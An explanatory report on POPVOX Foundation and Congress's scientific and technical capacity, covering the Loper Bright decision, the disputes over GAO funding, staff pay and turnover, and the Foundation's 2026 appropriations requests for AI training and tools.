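# POPVOX Foundation on Congress's scientific and technical expertise

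## POPVOX Foundation and the offices that advise Congress

POPVOX Foundation is a nonpartisan US nonprofit that trains congressional staff in new technology and proposes ways for Congress to modernize its operations. It began work in 2021, and most of its team are former congressional staff. The Foundation argues that Congress lacks the in-house capacity to legislate on artificial intelligence (AI) and to use it well. According to *A More Modern Congress*, FEDmanager's news summary of one Foundation report, the Foundation expects Congress to have more work now that the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision has ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws.

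### From a company to a foundation

The Foundation grew out of a technology company. Marci Harris, a lawyer, worked for the House Ways and Means Committee during the Affordable Care Act debates and kept a list of things that better technology could fix. Harris (2019) told a House committee in *Improving Constituent Engagement through Technology* that she had looked for the office that built such systems for Congress and found none. She could build something for House Democrats or Senate Republicans, but Congress had no nonpartisan equivalent of the Architect of the Capitol to look after the digital infrastructure of both chambers. In 2010 she left and started POPVOX, Inc. with Rachna Choudhry and Joshua Tauberer. Its website let constituents and organizations post positions on bills and send them to lawmakers.

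Over the next decade the company drifted into advising, training and publishing on how Congress uses technology. Harris called this "massive mission creep" in the FEDtalk podcast episode *Congress as First Branch, Once Again* and said the nonprofit was set up in early 2021 to house the work.

POPVOX describes the company and the Foundation as separate organizations. The company builds tools for lawmakers, staff and institutions, while the Foundation does research and capacity-building. The company's team page, however, lists Harris as both its chief executive and the Foundation's executive director. Anne Meeker, a former House casework director who was the Foundation's managing director in March 2026, has since moved to the company as director of government innovation. Aubrey Wilson took over as managing director that spring. She previously worked under a Republican chair as deputy staff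 director of the Committee on House Administration, which oversees the House's internal operations. At the Foundation, she leads AI education for members and staff.

Philanthropy pays for nearly everything the Foundation does. In 2024 it reported revenue of $1,388,803, all but $28 of it from gifts and grants, according to GrantWatch's *POPVOX FOUNDATION*, a digest of its tax return. It spent about $1.6 million, more than it took in, according to Lucido Data. The Hewlett Foundation, a large private grantmaker, recorded a two-year award of $300,000 in *POPVOX Foundation* (2022) and another of $100,000 for one year in *POPVOX Foundation* (2023).

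In *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Wilson (2026) told House appropriators that congressional staff trust the Foundation because of its "philanthropically funded, vendor-neutral position." The tax figures support the claim about philanthropy, although a total for gifts does not show whether a technology company was among the donors. Neutrality between vendors is harder to judge. Harris runs POPVOX, Inc., which builds tools for legislatures, and the Foundation asks the House to review new tools faster and to publish its requirements for suppliers. Those changes would help POPVOX, Inc. along with every other small vendor. This shared interest is relevant, but it is not evidence of bias. Wilson demonstrates several companies' models side by side in training sessions, and the tool she has described sending through House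 review was an open-source chatbot for new staff and interns.

### What the Foundation does

Most of the Foundation's direct contact with Congress comes through training. Wilson told Tews (2026), in *Can Congress Use AI?*, that staff are often uncomfortable asking their real questions at large briefings, so she trains one office at a time, at the invitation of the chief of staff. She first covers which tools each chamber permits and what the office's own policy is. She then explains what a large language model is (the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), how to write a good prompt, and how the permitted models' answers to the same question differ.

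The Foundation also publishes newsletters. *Keeping Pace* is a monthly on AI for congressional staff, *Voice/Mail* covers the relationship between constituents and legislators, and *Modern Parliament* covers legislatures around the world. From October 2023 until early 2024, the Foundation also published the *First Branch Forecast*, a newsletter on congressional governance that now belongs to the American Governance Institute. In the first issue of *Keeping Pace*, Wilson promised readers "no vendor bias, no asks, no politics." The same issue links to an interview in which she argues for a Congressional Capacity and Technology Office (C-TECH), a House office for AI training that the Foundation wants Congress to fund, so "no asks" describes the newsletter's practical tips more accurately than the newsletter as a whole.

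Reports and testimony make up much of the Foundation's other work, and it tends to try out what it recommends. Wilson (2025) described one such trial, the Departure Dialogues, in *Testimony for the Committee on House Administration's Subcommittee on Modernization and Innovation*. The Foundation and four partner organizations collected the experiences of former federal civil servants through videos and written surveys, then used an open-source AI tool to group the answers into themes that a congressional committee could read. Wilson offered the project as a model for committees that want to hear from many people at low cost.

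### Where a member of Congress gets technical advice

Congress has had no agency devoted to technology since 1995, when it defunded the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Members rely instead on a few offices that cover every subject. The table lists their funding for fiscal year 2026 (FY2026), as reported in the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026).

| Source of advice | What it offers | FY2026 funding |
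|---|---|---|
| Personal staff | Advise one member on all subjects, and handle letters and requests from constituents | $850.0 million for House offices and $645.4 million for Senate offices, including costs other than pay |
| Committee staff | Prepare bills, hearings and oversight in the committee's field | About $216 million in the House and $245 million in the Senate, including costs other than pay |
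| Congressional Research Service (CRS) | Part of the Library of Congress; answers questions from members and staff with nonpartisan research and legal analysis | $136.1 million |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Congress's auditor and investigator; studies federal programs and spending, and since 2019 has had a dedicated science and technology team | $811.9 million |
| Congressional Budget Office (CBO) | Estimates what bills would cost, and analyzes the budget and the economy | $74.8 million |

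Only a small part of this money pays for technical knowledge. Personal staff in particular have to cover several subjects. Harris, for example, covered tax, trade and health when she worked for a committee chairman.

Outside fellows, specialists who work in Congress for a limited time and are often funded by a nonprofit, fill some of the gap. TechCongress' *CDS Pilot Report* describes one such effort, in which a handful of technologists worked as Congressional Digital Service Fellows, with supporters including Schmidt Futures and the Ford Foundation. Fellows can bring knowledge that no office would otherwise hire, but they usually take it with them when the fellowship ends.

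Lobbyists are the other outside source. They supply a large volume of facts, arguments and draft text at no charge, on behalf of whoever employs them. Choudhry, who was a lobbyist for nonprofits before she co-founded POPVOX, told Technical.ly that Harris as a staffer was "bombarded with information" but not the information she needed. The volume has since grown. Harris told the House in 2019 that messages from third-party advocacy services had risen from 8.8 million in 2016 to 28 million in 2017, and Wilson reports that lobbyists and advocacy groups now contact Congress using AI agents, programs that carry out whole tasks on their own. Staffers without technical training have trouble telling which of these submissions are sound.

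### The pacing problem

The underlying problem, which the Foundation calls the "pacing problem," is the widening gap between fast-changing technology and slow-changing government. The phrase is older than the Foundation. In an essay for Apolitical, *Here's what happens when tech outpaces government*, Harris credits it to Gary Marchant, a professor at Arizona State University, and his co-editors, who meant that law and ethical oversight respond too slowly to science. Harris and the political scientists Claire Abernathy and Kevin Esterling then applied the phrase to Congress's own equipment, and a House select committee on modernization used it in *Modernize and Revitalize House Technology* to describe how Congress trails the private sector and the executive branch.

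The Foundation uses the term "pacing problem" for both gaps, so it covers social media that Congress fails to regulate as well as a congressional office with outdated software. The gaps can have different causes. Congress may leave an industry alone because members disagree about what to do, and better software would not settle that disagreement.

Wilson's 2026 testimony puts the problem especially strongly. She describes Congress's rate of innovation as relatively flat against exponential progress elsewhere, which leaves a deficit that Congress "will never overcome". She measures neither rate. Her evidence is that some House reviews of new software take more than a year and some submissions never receive a formal answer. The Foundation's own chatbot for new staff went to the House for approval in February 2025 and still had no decision by mid-December. These cases are good evidence that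 the review process is slow, but weak evidence that Congress can never catch up, and Wilson herself presents her funding requests as a way to begin closing the gap. A more defensible claim is that the gap will grow as long as Congress works as it does now.

### Three meanings of technical capacity

"Technical capacity" can refer to three different abilities, and an argument for one of them is not automatically an argument for the others.

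One kind of expertise Congress needs is enough knowledge of AI to write law on it. For example, the staff of a committee that wants to regulate AI agents must know that an agent can carry out a whole workflow unattended, while a chatbot needs a person to prompt it at each step. Otherwise, the bill's definitions will cover the wrong products. Harris's standard example of failure is the Facebook hearings, where members' questions showed how little they knew about the company.

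Another is being able to use AI in congressional work. *Fall in Love with AI*, a training handout from the Foundation for American Innovation and POPVOX Foundation, asked staff to imagine that a bill was ready for introduction and needed cosponsors. They were to have a chatbot draft the "Dear Colleague" letter that a member sends to recruit cosponsors, and to check the output as they would check an intern's.

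The last is producing technology assessments, which study what a technology can do, its likely effects, and the policy options open to lawmakers. An assessment of AI in drug development, for example, would explain which steps the software can speed up, what could go wrong for patients, and what Congress might do about it. OTA once produced them, and GAO's science team does so today.

The Foundation works mostly on how legislatures use AI. Wilson said in December 2025 that much of its work over the previous two years had concerned how they adopt AI to improve day-to-day operations. Her three funding requests in 2026 were for training, experiments with AI tools, and faster approval of software. *Keeping Pace* also explains some of the technology itself and describes plainly what agents are.

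But the case for this work often rests on the need to write good law. Wilson closed her 2026 testimony by reminding appropriators that Congress is writing the laws that will govern AI, and then asked for help with using AI. The argument has some merit, because a staffer who has watched a chatbot invent a citation knows something about the technology that a briefing may not convey. Practice with a chatbot, however, will not teach anyone how to set a safety standard for a frontier model or assign liability for an accident. The strength of the Foundation's case depends a good deal on how much using AI helps staff write laws about it.

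### How Legislative Branch appropriations work

Most of what the Foundation wants requires money or an instruction to a congressional office, so its main channel of influence is the Legislative Branch appropriations bill. The bill funds Congress and its nonpartisan support agencies, such as CRS, GAO and CBO. This is the smallest of the 12 annual appropriations bills, at about 0.4% of the spending that Congress votes on each year.

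The process starts with requests from the offices and agencies, which the president must include in the federal budget without change. For FY2027, which began on October 1, 2026, the requests totaled $8.51 billion, 17.3% more than Congress had provided the year before. Subcommittees in the House and Senate then hold hearings. Each chamber's subcommittee and full Appropriations Committee normally debate, amend and vote on a bill, a step called markup, before it goes to the floor. By custom, each chamber sets its own housekeeping budget and the other accepts it. The two chambers must agree on funding for the shared agencies, and the president signs the final bill.

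The House subcommittee approved its FY2027 bill by 5 votes to 4 on April 30, 2026, and the full committee approved it by 34 to 28 on May 20, after a dispute over GAO's budget and other matters. Delay is normal, as Congress settled Legislative Branch funding by October 1 in only six of the 30 fiscal years from 1997 to 2026. This year the House cleared a stopgap on September 1 to keep the government open through December 11, Marcia Smith reported in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the last five of its funding bills on November 16.

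An outside group enters this process by sending written testimony to the subcommittees. For 2026, the House Appropriations Committee's *Notice of the FY 2027 Members' Day Hearing and Public Witness Testimony* (2026) allowed five double-spaced pages and required the first paragraph to name the agency, the program and the amount of money. The author had to email the testimony by March 13 with a disclosure form, without which the subcommittee would not consider it. Members of Congress could also speak for five minutes at the March 17 hearing, but the notice allowed the public to submit only written testimony. Outside groups had testified in person a year earlier, at what Roll Call's *Outside groups call on Congress to buck the trend and invest* (2025) described as the subcommittee's first public witness day in years. The Senate subcommittee scheduled no hearing for outside witnesses in 2026.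 It accepted four single-spaced pages of written testimony until May 15, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Outside Witness Testimony Instructions* (2026).

Wilson's testimony follows the House format closely. Its opening paragraph asks for $1 million for C-TECH, $650,000 for eight legislative offices and agencies to experiment with AI tools, and $500,000 to speed up the House's review of new technology. The requests total $2.15 million; the previous year's bill was worth more than $7 billion. *Testimony Related to Strengthening Congressional Casework* (Meeker, 2026), a second Foundation submission for the same hearing, covers the help that congressional offices give constituents in dealing with federal agencies. Two years earlier, Wilson and Swift (2024) had asked the subcommittee for changes to the House's talent office, data management and joint technology work with the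 Senate, and pointed out that they came from opposite sides of the aisle.

A group can also gain something without winning money. Appropriators use the committee report that comes with each bill to tell offices what to do with their funds, and a sentence there may be easier to get than a new budget line. In May 2026 the House committee added report language on staff recruitment and retention, among other things. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges House Subcommittee to Resume Public Witness Days* reproduces a coalition letter that credits public witness hearings with inspiring such directions in the past.

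Anyone who meets the format requirements can file testimony, so the Foundation's submissions do not by themselves show influence. The clearest claim of a result comes from POPVOX, which credits Meeker's testimony to a different committee, the House's modernization committee, with inspiring recommendations that led to CaseCompass, a project to combine data on the House's incoming casework. That is the company's own account of an employee's work, and other groups were pressing the same committee at the time. Harris has described them as an informal "cohort" that shared information and often chose one person to speak on an issue, so it is hard to say whose testimony persuaded the committee.

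## The case for more expertise inside Congress

Harris set out the case for in-house experts in a 2025 op-ed, The Hill's *A year after Loper Bright, Congress has failed to step up*. House appropriators had just released a bill to halve GAO's budget, on the same day that a select committee met to discuss AI and competition with China. Her argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. *Loper Bright* moved responsibility for settling unclear law from federal agencies to Congress.
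2. Congress cannot write precise law on AI without people who know the subject.
3. Congress is cutting the experts it already has.
4. Congress must therefore rebuild its expertise. It should restore the support agencies' budgets, hire and keep staff with legal, scientific and technical knowledge, and modernize its own technology, including with AI.

The conclusion could hold even if Congress were cutting nobody, since it might already have had too few experts. But the cuts make the op-ed's argument urgent, and they are the easiest part of it to check.

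### What *Loper Bright* changed

For four decades, federal courts followed the *Chevron* doctrine, accepting the responsible agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law even when the judge would have chosen another. The Supreme Court overturned it in June 2024. Judges now decide for themselves what a law best means, though they may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive.

Suppose Congress requires AI developers to run safety tests on every "new model" before release but does not define the term. A company takes a model that another firm has already tested, trains it further on medical records and sells it to hospitals. The agency issues a rule that further training creates a new model, and the company sues. Under *Chevron*, the court would have upheld the rule if "new model" was ambiguous and the agency's reading was reasonable. Both are probably true, so the agency would probably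 have won. Today the judge could decide that "new model" best describes a model trained from scratch. Products built on existing models would then be exempt from testing until Congress amended the law.

Congress could prevent this lawsuit by defining "new model" in the law, for example by stating how much further training makes a model new. It could also expressly direct the agency to define the term by rule. Under *Loper Bright*, courts must respect such a delegation, provided the agency stays within its limits. Delegation requires much less technical knowledge of Congress, because staff would need to foresee a dispute over the term but would not need to know how to define it.

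Harris's first premise therefore needs some adjustment. The power to settle ambiguities passed from agencies to judges, while Congress's power to write laws stayed the same. Congress has more to do only if it dislikes judges' decisions or wants to keep them from deciding. Harris largely accepts this, as she warns that the courts will decide if Congress does not act.

Her evidence of the effect so far is mixed. She reports in The Hill that lower courts cited the decision more than 400 times in six months, but that count does not show how many rules courts struck down. She also lists the federal ban on bump stocks, devices that let a rifle fire faster, among the rules that courts are now undoing. The Supreme Court struck down that ban two weeks before *Loper Bright*, in a case whose outcome did not depend on deference.

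The Supreme Court had already limited agencies before this ruling. Maya Kornberg and Martha Kinsella of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, argued in *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (2023) that those earlier limits meant Congress would have to legislate more often and in greater detail.

### Can Congress write precise law on AI?

Justice Elena Kagan raised the main doubt during oral argument in *Loper Bright*. She said that on AI, Congress "can hardly see a week into the future" and knows that any law it passes will have gaps. She was arguing for keeping deference to agencies, since a Congress that expects gaps would presumably want a specialist agency to fill them. Harris replies that the majority rejected this argument and that the Constitution gives lawmaking to Congress "whether it likes it or not." But she concedes that a year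 later the doubts looked well founded, because Congress had taken no meaningful steps to update the affected laws.

Her reply settles who has the duty to make law, but not whether Congress can do it well for a technology that changes this quickly. In-house experts would solve part of the problem. Someone who knows the industry could foresee the dispute over "new model" and tell a drafter that companies routinely build on one another's models. But no expert can say with confidence how developers will build models in five years, so Congress would also have to delegate expressly or set a date for reviewing the law. Kagan's doubt is compatible with hiring more experts, but it counts against relying on precise definitions to last.

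Some evidence suggests that a lack of expertise leads to worse law. Kornberg and Kinsella point to a 2009 law that put $30 billion of federal money into digitizing medical records but did not address how hospitals would transfer records to one another. They also describe a "virtual fence" of sensors and cameras on the border, on which Congress spent nearly $1 billion between 2005 and 2011. Signs of technical problems appeared as early as 2007, but Congress apparently relied on assurances from the contractor, Boeing. In both cases a knowledgeable staffer might have asked the right question in time, although nobody can show that Congress would have listened.

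The Brennan Center paper also cites a study in which bills that used research language were 2.2 times more likely than others to get out of committee and 82% more likely to become law. This is weaker support than it seems, because bills with serious sponsors and experienced staff may be more likely both to use such language and to pass. Passing also doesn't mean that a law is precise or works as intended.

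Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft framework for frontier AI models in June 2026 that ran to nearly 270 pages, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. A long draft is not necessarily precise, but this one suggests that Congress can write detailed AI proposals with the staff it has. The shortage of experts is more likely to affect how well other members and their staff can judge such a draft.

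### The fiscal 2026 cuts did not become law

Harris described the House proposal accurately. In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28, along party lines, for a bill that would cut GAO's budget by nearly half, according to Roll Call's *House appropriators approve Legislative Branch bill with GAO cuts* (2025). The Library of Congress, which includes CRS, would have received $767.6 million, about 10% less than before.

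The two parties gave different reasons for the cuts. Roll Call's *House subcommittee advances Legislative Branch spending bill* (2025) reports that the subcommittee's Republican chair, David Valadao, said Congress should "lead by example" on spending, while the senior Democrat, Adriano Espaillat, called the Library's cut political. President Trump had fired the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden, in May 2025, and Library staff had blocked Justice Department officials from entering the copyright offices.

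Senate appropriators instead kept funding for both agencies level, and the full Senate passed the bill 81 to 15. The final act, which became law on November 12, 2025, after a shutdown, gave GAO $811.9 million and the Library $852.2 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 2026* (2025). Both figures matched the previous year's funding.

Harris described one committee's proposal as something Congress had done when she wrote that Congress was "actively dismantling its own capacity" and that the agencies "are being gutted." Level funding does reduce what an agency can do, since pay and prices rise, but by far less than a 50% cut would.

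Harris also wrote that the cuts would eliminate more than 1,000 expert positions. Few would have been AI experts. GAO has about 3,000 employees, and its science and technology team had 157 in August 2023. CRS accounts for only about 16% of the Library's appropriation, so a 10% cut to the Library would not necessarily have meant a 10% cut to CRS.

### Fiscal 2027 and the dispute over GAO

The House committee tried again in May 2026 with an FY2027 bill that would cut GAO's budget by $200 million, or about 25%, to $611.9 million, Roll Call reported. Democrats on the committee said this would eliminate over 1,000 jobs. The bill would also add $50 million to House members' office budgets, bringing them to $900 million, so the committee was not cutting congressional staff across the board. Valadao said in the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Legislative Branch Appropriations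 Act* (2026) that the bill reduced unnecessary spending and refocused priorities "on core responsibilities."

Much of the fight over GAO concerns presidential power. A 1974 law restricts the president's ability to withhold money that Congress has appropriated, a practice known as impoundment. GAO has repeatedly found that the Trump administration broke this law. In September 2026, it said the president's cancellation of $810 million without Congress's approval was illegal. Russ Vought, the White House budget director, responded that GAO "has become hyper partisan" (Krawzak, 2026, *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*). The administration also argues that GAO, as part of the legislative branch, has no authority over the executive.

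The House bill would bar GAO from suing over impoundments unless Congress specifically authorized the suit. Democrats on the committee tried to remove that ban and lost 28 to 34, according to the Congressional Research Service. Their attempt to add money for GAO failed 27 to 33. Harris's argument that Congress badly needs AI experts does little to answer Vought's complaint, so it offers GAO's budget only limited protection.

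GAO has also lacked a permanent head since Gene Dodaro retired in 2025. On November 16, 2026, Trump nominated Eric Ueland for the 15-year term. Ueland is a senior official in the White House budget office, which GAO has accused of breaking the law. Democrats objected to the choice and to Republicans skipping the bipartisan deliberations of the congressional commission that by law recommends candidates. Republican senators Thom Tillis and John Curtis also expressed concerns. *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee* (Heckman, 2026) reports that a Senate committee had advanced the nomination by December 1, but Tillis was keeping it out of a group vote on several nominees.

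The choice of GAO's leader matters for Congress's supply of expertise as well as for oversight. Kornberg and Kinsella cite research finding that congressional staff of both parties trusted the support agencies, and that even the most ideological staffers trusted them twice as much as outside sources on their own side. If one party came to see GAO's leader as an opponent, the agency's technical reports might lose readers, no matter how many specialists wrote them.

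Senate Republicans released a draft much more favorable to GAO on November 12. It would raise GAO's budget to $860 million, nearly 6% more than in FY2026, and contains no ban on lawsuits (Heller, 2026, *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*). A dispute over total spending had kept the Senate committee from marking up any of its 12 bills, so this one is still a draft.

Neither version was law as the December 11 deadline approached. Negotiators had ended the previous weekend without a deal, according to Cohen (2026), in *BGOV Budget*. House Republicans were proposing a stopgap through March 31, and a dispute over the farm bill threatened to complicate it, according to Brumidi Group's *Appropriations Update* (2026). A stopgap normally continues the previous year's funding, so it would spare GAO a cut for now and postpone the final decision until after Democrats take power in the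 new Congress. The 25% cut would then be unlikely to survive, since Democrats opposed it in committee.

### The longer decline in staff

The claim that Congress has cut its experts is much stronger when the comparison covers several decades. *The Congressional Futures Office* (Tudor and Warner 2019), a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, measures staff losses from 1985. The Brennan Center mostly started from 1994, the year before Congress made deep cuts to its own institutions.

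| Staff | Change | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRS | Down 29% | 1985–2015 | Tudor and Warner |
| CRS | Down more than 27% | 1994–2015 | Brennan Center |
| GAO | Down 41% | 1985–2015 | Tudor and Warner |
| GAO | Down nearly 35% | 1994–2015 | Brennan Center |
| All congressional committees | Down 35% | 1985–2015 | Tudor and Warner |
| House and Senate science committees | Down 42% | 1985–2015 | Tudor and Warner |
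| House science committee | Down nearly 45% | 1994–2016 | Brennan Center |

Together, the two sets of figures imply that most of the losses at CRS and GAO came after 1994. They stop a decade ago, so they cannot show that Congress is cutting now. GAO had about 3,170 employees in 2020 and has some 3,000 today. Its budget rose from $680.2 million to $811.9 million between 2020 and FY2026, and CRS's rose from about $107 million in 2015 to $136.1 million. Neither increase kept up with consumer prices. The record suggests that Congress never reversed the large earlier losses, and that the agencies' resources have since shrunk slowly in real terms.

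According to the Congressional Research Service, the legislative branch's share of discretionary spending has stayed fairly stable since at least FY1976, ranging from 0.28% in FY2020 to 0.48% in FY1995. Tudor and Warner found that almost all the real growth in Congress's appropriations over the two decades before their brief went to non-legislative activities, such as running the Capitol complex. The Senate's FY2027 draft follows a similar pattern and would add nearly $83 million for the Capitol Police and about $48 million for GAO.

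### Too much advice to absorb

Tudor and Warner accept that Congress has lost staff, but they think its critical shortage is of "absorptive capacity," the ability to recognize useful outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. Congress already receives a great deal of advice. In 2017 members and staff opened CRS products more than 658,300 times, and CRS answered requests with 11,100 reports and other products. The country had over 1,800 think tanks. Inflation-adjusted lobbying spending grew sixfold between 1983 and 2013.

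The Belfer Center's *Building a 21st Century Congress*, which draws on more than 140 former members, staffers, scientists, lobbyists and others, similarly concludes that much of the information Congress gets is biased, too dense to use quickly or unclear about what it means for policy.

This view overlaps with Harris's. Both Belfer Center publications attribute part of the problem to the loss of staff and recommend a new support body for science and technology. Harris's experience as a staffer, swamped with information that was not what she needed, fits their account well. The two views differ in practice on whom Congress should hire. On the absorption view, another specialist who writes long reports would add to the overload, while a technically trained person inside a committee could tell colleagues which reports to trust. The Foundation's training and its AI tools for sorting submissions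 also make more sense as remedies for poor absorption than for a shortage of facts.

Other parts of Tudor and Warner's diagnosis are harder to reconcile with Harris's argument. They report that the House held about 6,000 hearings a year in the 1970s but only 2,000 in 2014, and that roughly 40% of major legislation in the 2013–14 Congress bypassed committees. If party leaders write the important bills, experts on committee staffs will have little influence over them. Tudor and Warner also cite evidence that expertise can deepen partisan conflict on prominent issues, because each side uses it to justify a position it already holds. Hiring more experts would not fix either problem. Tudor and Warner do see more room for expertise on issues where the parties have not yet taken sides, which makes early AI policy a better place to try adding it than most.

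### Congress could pay and chooses not to

Kevin Kosar, a former CRS employee now at the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank, told Transformer that Congress can make its support agencies as large as it likes but does not seem to want to expand them. He asks why it relies on technology companies for expertise "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself." Cost is a poor excuse, since the legislative branch's budget is a tiny share of federal spending. But voters often assume that Congress is already overstaffed, so few politicians will argue for more staff.

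The Belfer Center authors add a motive inside Congress: party leaders may resist larger committee staffs because they would weaken the leaders' own authority.

Congress has not restored the lost positions in three decades, which is consistent with Kosar's view. The recent budget votes fit it less well, because Congress was divided over GAO. House Republicans twice voted to cut the agency's budget, and the Senate protected it. Unwillingness therefore describes the failure to expand better than it describes the fight over cuts.

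If Kosar is right, Harris's op-ed addresses the wrong obstacle. Members may already know that they lack expertise and still see no reward in funding it. Advocates would then do better to make it politically easier for members to agree, by asking for small sums or for changes that need no new money. The Foundation's modest 2026 requests fit that approach better than Harris's call to rebuild the support agencies.

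## Staff pay, turnover and AI training

Congress can lose expertise through turnover even when it cuts no positions. If a staffer spends two years learning how companies build AI models and then leaves, the office has to start again with a newcomer. The Foundation's proposals for staff are mostly about training, better tools and better data on the workforce, and it has said much less about pay.

### What staff earn and how long they stay

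The most detailed pay figures, from 2020, are in *Fair Pay*, an analysis by the political reform group Issue One. Staff assistants, who hold the most common entry-level job, earned a median of $38,730. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that a single adult in Washington needed $42,610 to cover basic expenses. About 70% of staff assistants in Washington earned less than that, as did 13% of all congressional staff based there.

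The House has since raised both the maximum and minimum staff salaries. In 2021 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker, lifted the maximum from $174,000 to $199,300, which let top aides earn more than members of Congress. Issue One estimated that the changes then under way would affect only about 3% of staff. The next year the House set a minimum salary of $45,000, more than the median staff assistant or legislative correspondent had earned in 2020. Pay is "still a huge problem," according to First Branch Forecast's *The Umpire Strikes Back*.

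Transformer reports that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and others offer salaries and stock that Congress could not match. Kosar told the outlet that Congress should not expect to hire people at the cutting edge of AI, but could hire people who know much more about it than the average legislator. Britain exempted its AI Security Institute from the usual limits on civil service pay. Although a raise of a few thousand dollars would not bring an AI engineer to Congress, it might keep a legislative assistant there long enough to learn about AI.

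The fullest evidence on turnover comes from the Congressional Capacity Surveys of 2017 and 2019. Researchers asked staff in both chambers about their backgrounds, career plans, policy views and daily work, and tested their knowledge of procedure and policy. They combined the answers from both rounds and analyzed them alongside public records of legislative spending. Both surveys predate the recent pay rises and ChatGPT.

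Staff had worked in Congress for 3.1 years on average, and about a third of legislative staffers had not yet served a full two-year Congress. About 65% planned to leave within five years, and 43% by the end of the current Congress. Between 40% and 45% expected to move to the private sector next. About half of that group, or roughly one staffer in five, wanted to become lobbyists. Some people who intend to leave end up staying.

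Staffers with longer service knew more about both procedure and policy, whatever their assignments. This supports spending money to retain staff, although those who know the work well may also be the most inclined to stay. Workload, as well as pay, put a strain on staff. More than 65% worked at least 50 hours a week, and the average legislative staffer handled between two and six subjects a day. A raise would not reduce that workload or protect the job of a staffer whose boss loses an election.

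### The Foundation's proposals for the workforce

In their 2024 *Testimony Related to the Establishment and Scope of the House Office*, Wilson and Swift supported an existing proposal for a House Office of Talent Management. The office would belong to the Chief Administrative Officer (CAO), who runs the House's technology, payroll and other services. They wanted full-time staff to collect data on recruitment, turnover and staffers' backgrounds, find the points at which the House loses people, and test ways to keep them. Employees could decline to supply information that was not already public.

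Such an office could find, for example, that aides who cover technology leave sooner than aides who cover farming, but it could not raise their pay, because each member sets salaries within a fixed office budget.

The Foundation also wants the House to let offices hire more people. A 1979 law limits each member to 18 permanent employees, plus a few part-time and temporary ones. In its recommendations for the 2025 House rules, POPVOX Foundation called the cap outdated and said that lifting it would let offices take on more part-time staff and paid interns. Lifting the cap would relieve overwork, but without a larger budget it could make the pay problem worse. For example, if an office that spends $1.2 million on 18 people hired two more from the same budget, average pay would fall from about $67,000 to $60,000.

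Another of the Foundation's proposed rules changes would give fellows and detailees, who are on loan from federal agencies, the same laptops and phones as regular staff. They would also get remote access to the House network after a security review, if their office thought it necessary. This would cost little and avoid wasting their skills, since technologists can give an office only limited help if they cannot open its files.

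The Foundation named no salary figure in the 2024 testimony, the rules recommendations or Wilson's 2026 testimony. Daniel Schuman, who writes the *First Branch Forecast*, went further in 2016, calling for Congress to triple its staff and double their pay. Representative Rashida Tlaib asked the subcommittee in 2026 for $20 million for a childcare benefit for House staff, according to America Labs' *Legislative branch appropriations documents*. That is more than nine times what Wilson requested for AI at the same hearing.

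The House's FY2027 bill would do more for pay than any of the Foundation's proposals. Its extra $50 million for members' offices comes to about $113,000 per office, which members could spend on salaries or other office needs. But the bill would also cut funding for House committees other than Appropriations by 5.4%, to $174.8 million, according to the Congressional Research Service. The House had requested a 14% increase. The bill would therefore add money for members' offices, where staff have the least expertise, while cutting it for committees, where expertise is easiest to build because staff can specialize.

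### Wilson's three requests

The table breaks down the three requests in Wilson's March 2026 testimony.

| Request | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| C-TECH | A new House office | $1,000,000 |
| Experimentation fund | Congressional Budget Office | $250,000 |
| | Congressional Research Service | $100,000 |
| | Joint Committee on Taxation, House Legislative Counsel, Law Revision Counsel, Architect of the Capitol, House Sergeant at Arms and House Clerk | $50,000 each |
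| Faster technology reviews | The CAO's technology office | $500,000 |
| **Total** | | **$2,150,000** |

The total is about 0.03% of the $7.3 billion in the House Appropriations Committee's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026). Transformer reports that Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on lobbying in 2025, nearly three times as much.

The new office, C-TECH, would start with six staff, who would train members' offices and committees, hold office hours and write practical guides. Wilson modeled it on the House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, a small independent office that the House set up in the 2019–20 Congress to do a job no existing office was designed for.

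The House already provides some AI support, but it is weak. Wilson says the CAO's AI Center of Excellence has operated without dedicated staff or money. Microsoft began training House staff in February 2026 as part of the rollout of its Copilot assistant. Although a supplier has good reason to teach its own product well, it has little reason to explain when a competitor's would work better, which is a good argument for the House to employ its own trainer.

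Staff also face confusing rules on AI. Wilson told Tews that the House had approved ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, while the Senate had approved all but Claude. Some members have banned AI in their offices, and some staffers have never opened a chatbot. Others use AI on their own initiative. Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing* (2026) describes an aide named Florman who used a personal Gemini subscription for a side project. The notes to *An Artificially Intelligent Congress*, a Highway to Hill podcast with Wilson, list "shadow AI users who don't know the rules" among the risks.

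The staffing plan looks feasible. The House has about 440 member offices, or about 73 for each of the six employees. At one or two sessions a week, each employee could visit all of their assigned offices once a year and still have time for committees. The budget allows about $167,000 per employee, including benefits and other costs. High turnover would force C-TECH to keep repeating the basics, but it is also a reason to have a permanent team, since most staff who took a one-time course would soon leave.

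Under the experimentation fund, each of the eight offices would have a year to compare at least two AI products, in a trial led by the people who do the substantive work. A lawyer in the Office of the Legislative Counsel, which drafts bills for members, might test whether a model can find every existing law that a new bill would need to amend. Wilson left out GAO because it already has an Innovation Lab. She does not explain why the Congressional Budget Office should get two and a half times as much as CRS, which has a much larger budget. Grants of $50,000 could cover software for a small trial but not much of the staff time needed to judge the results.

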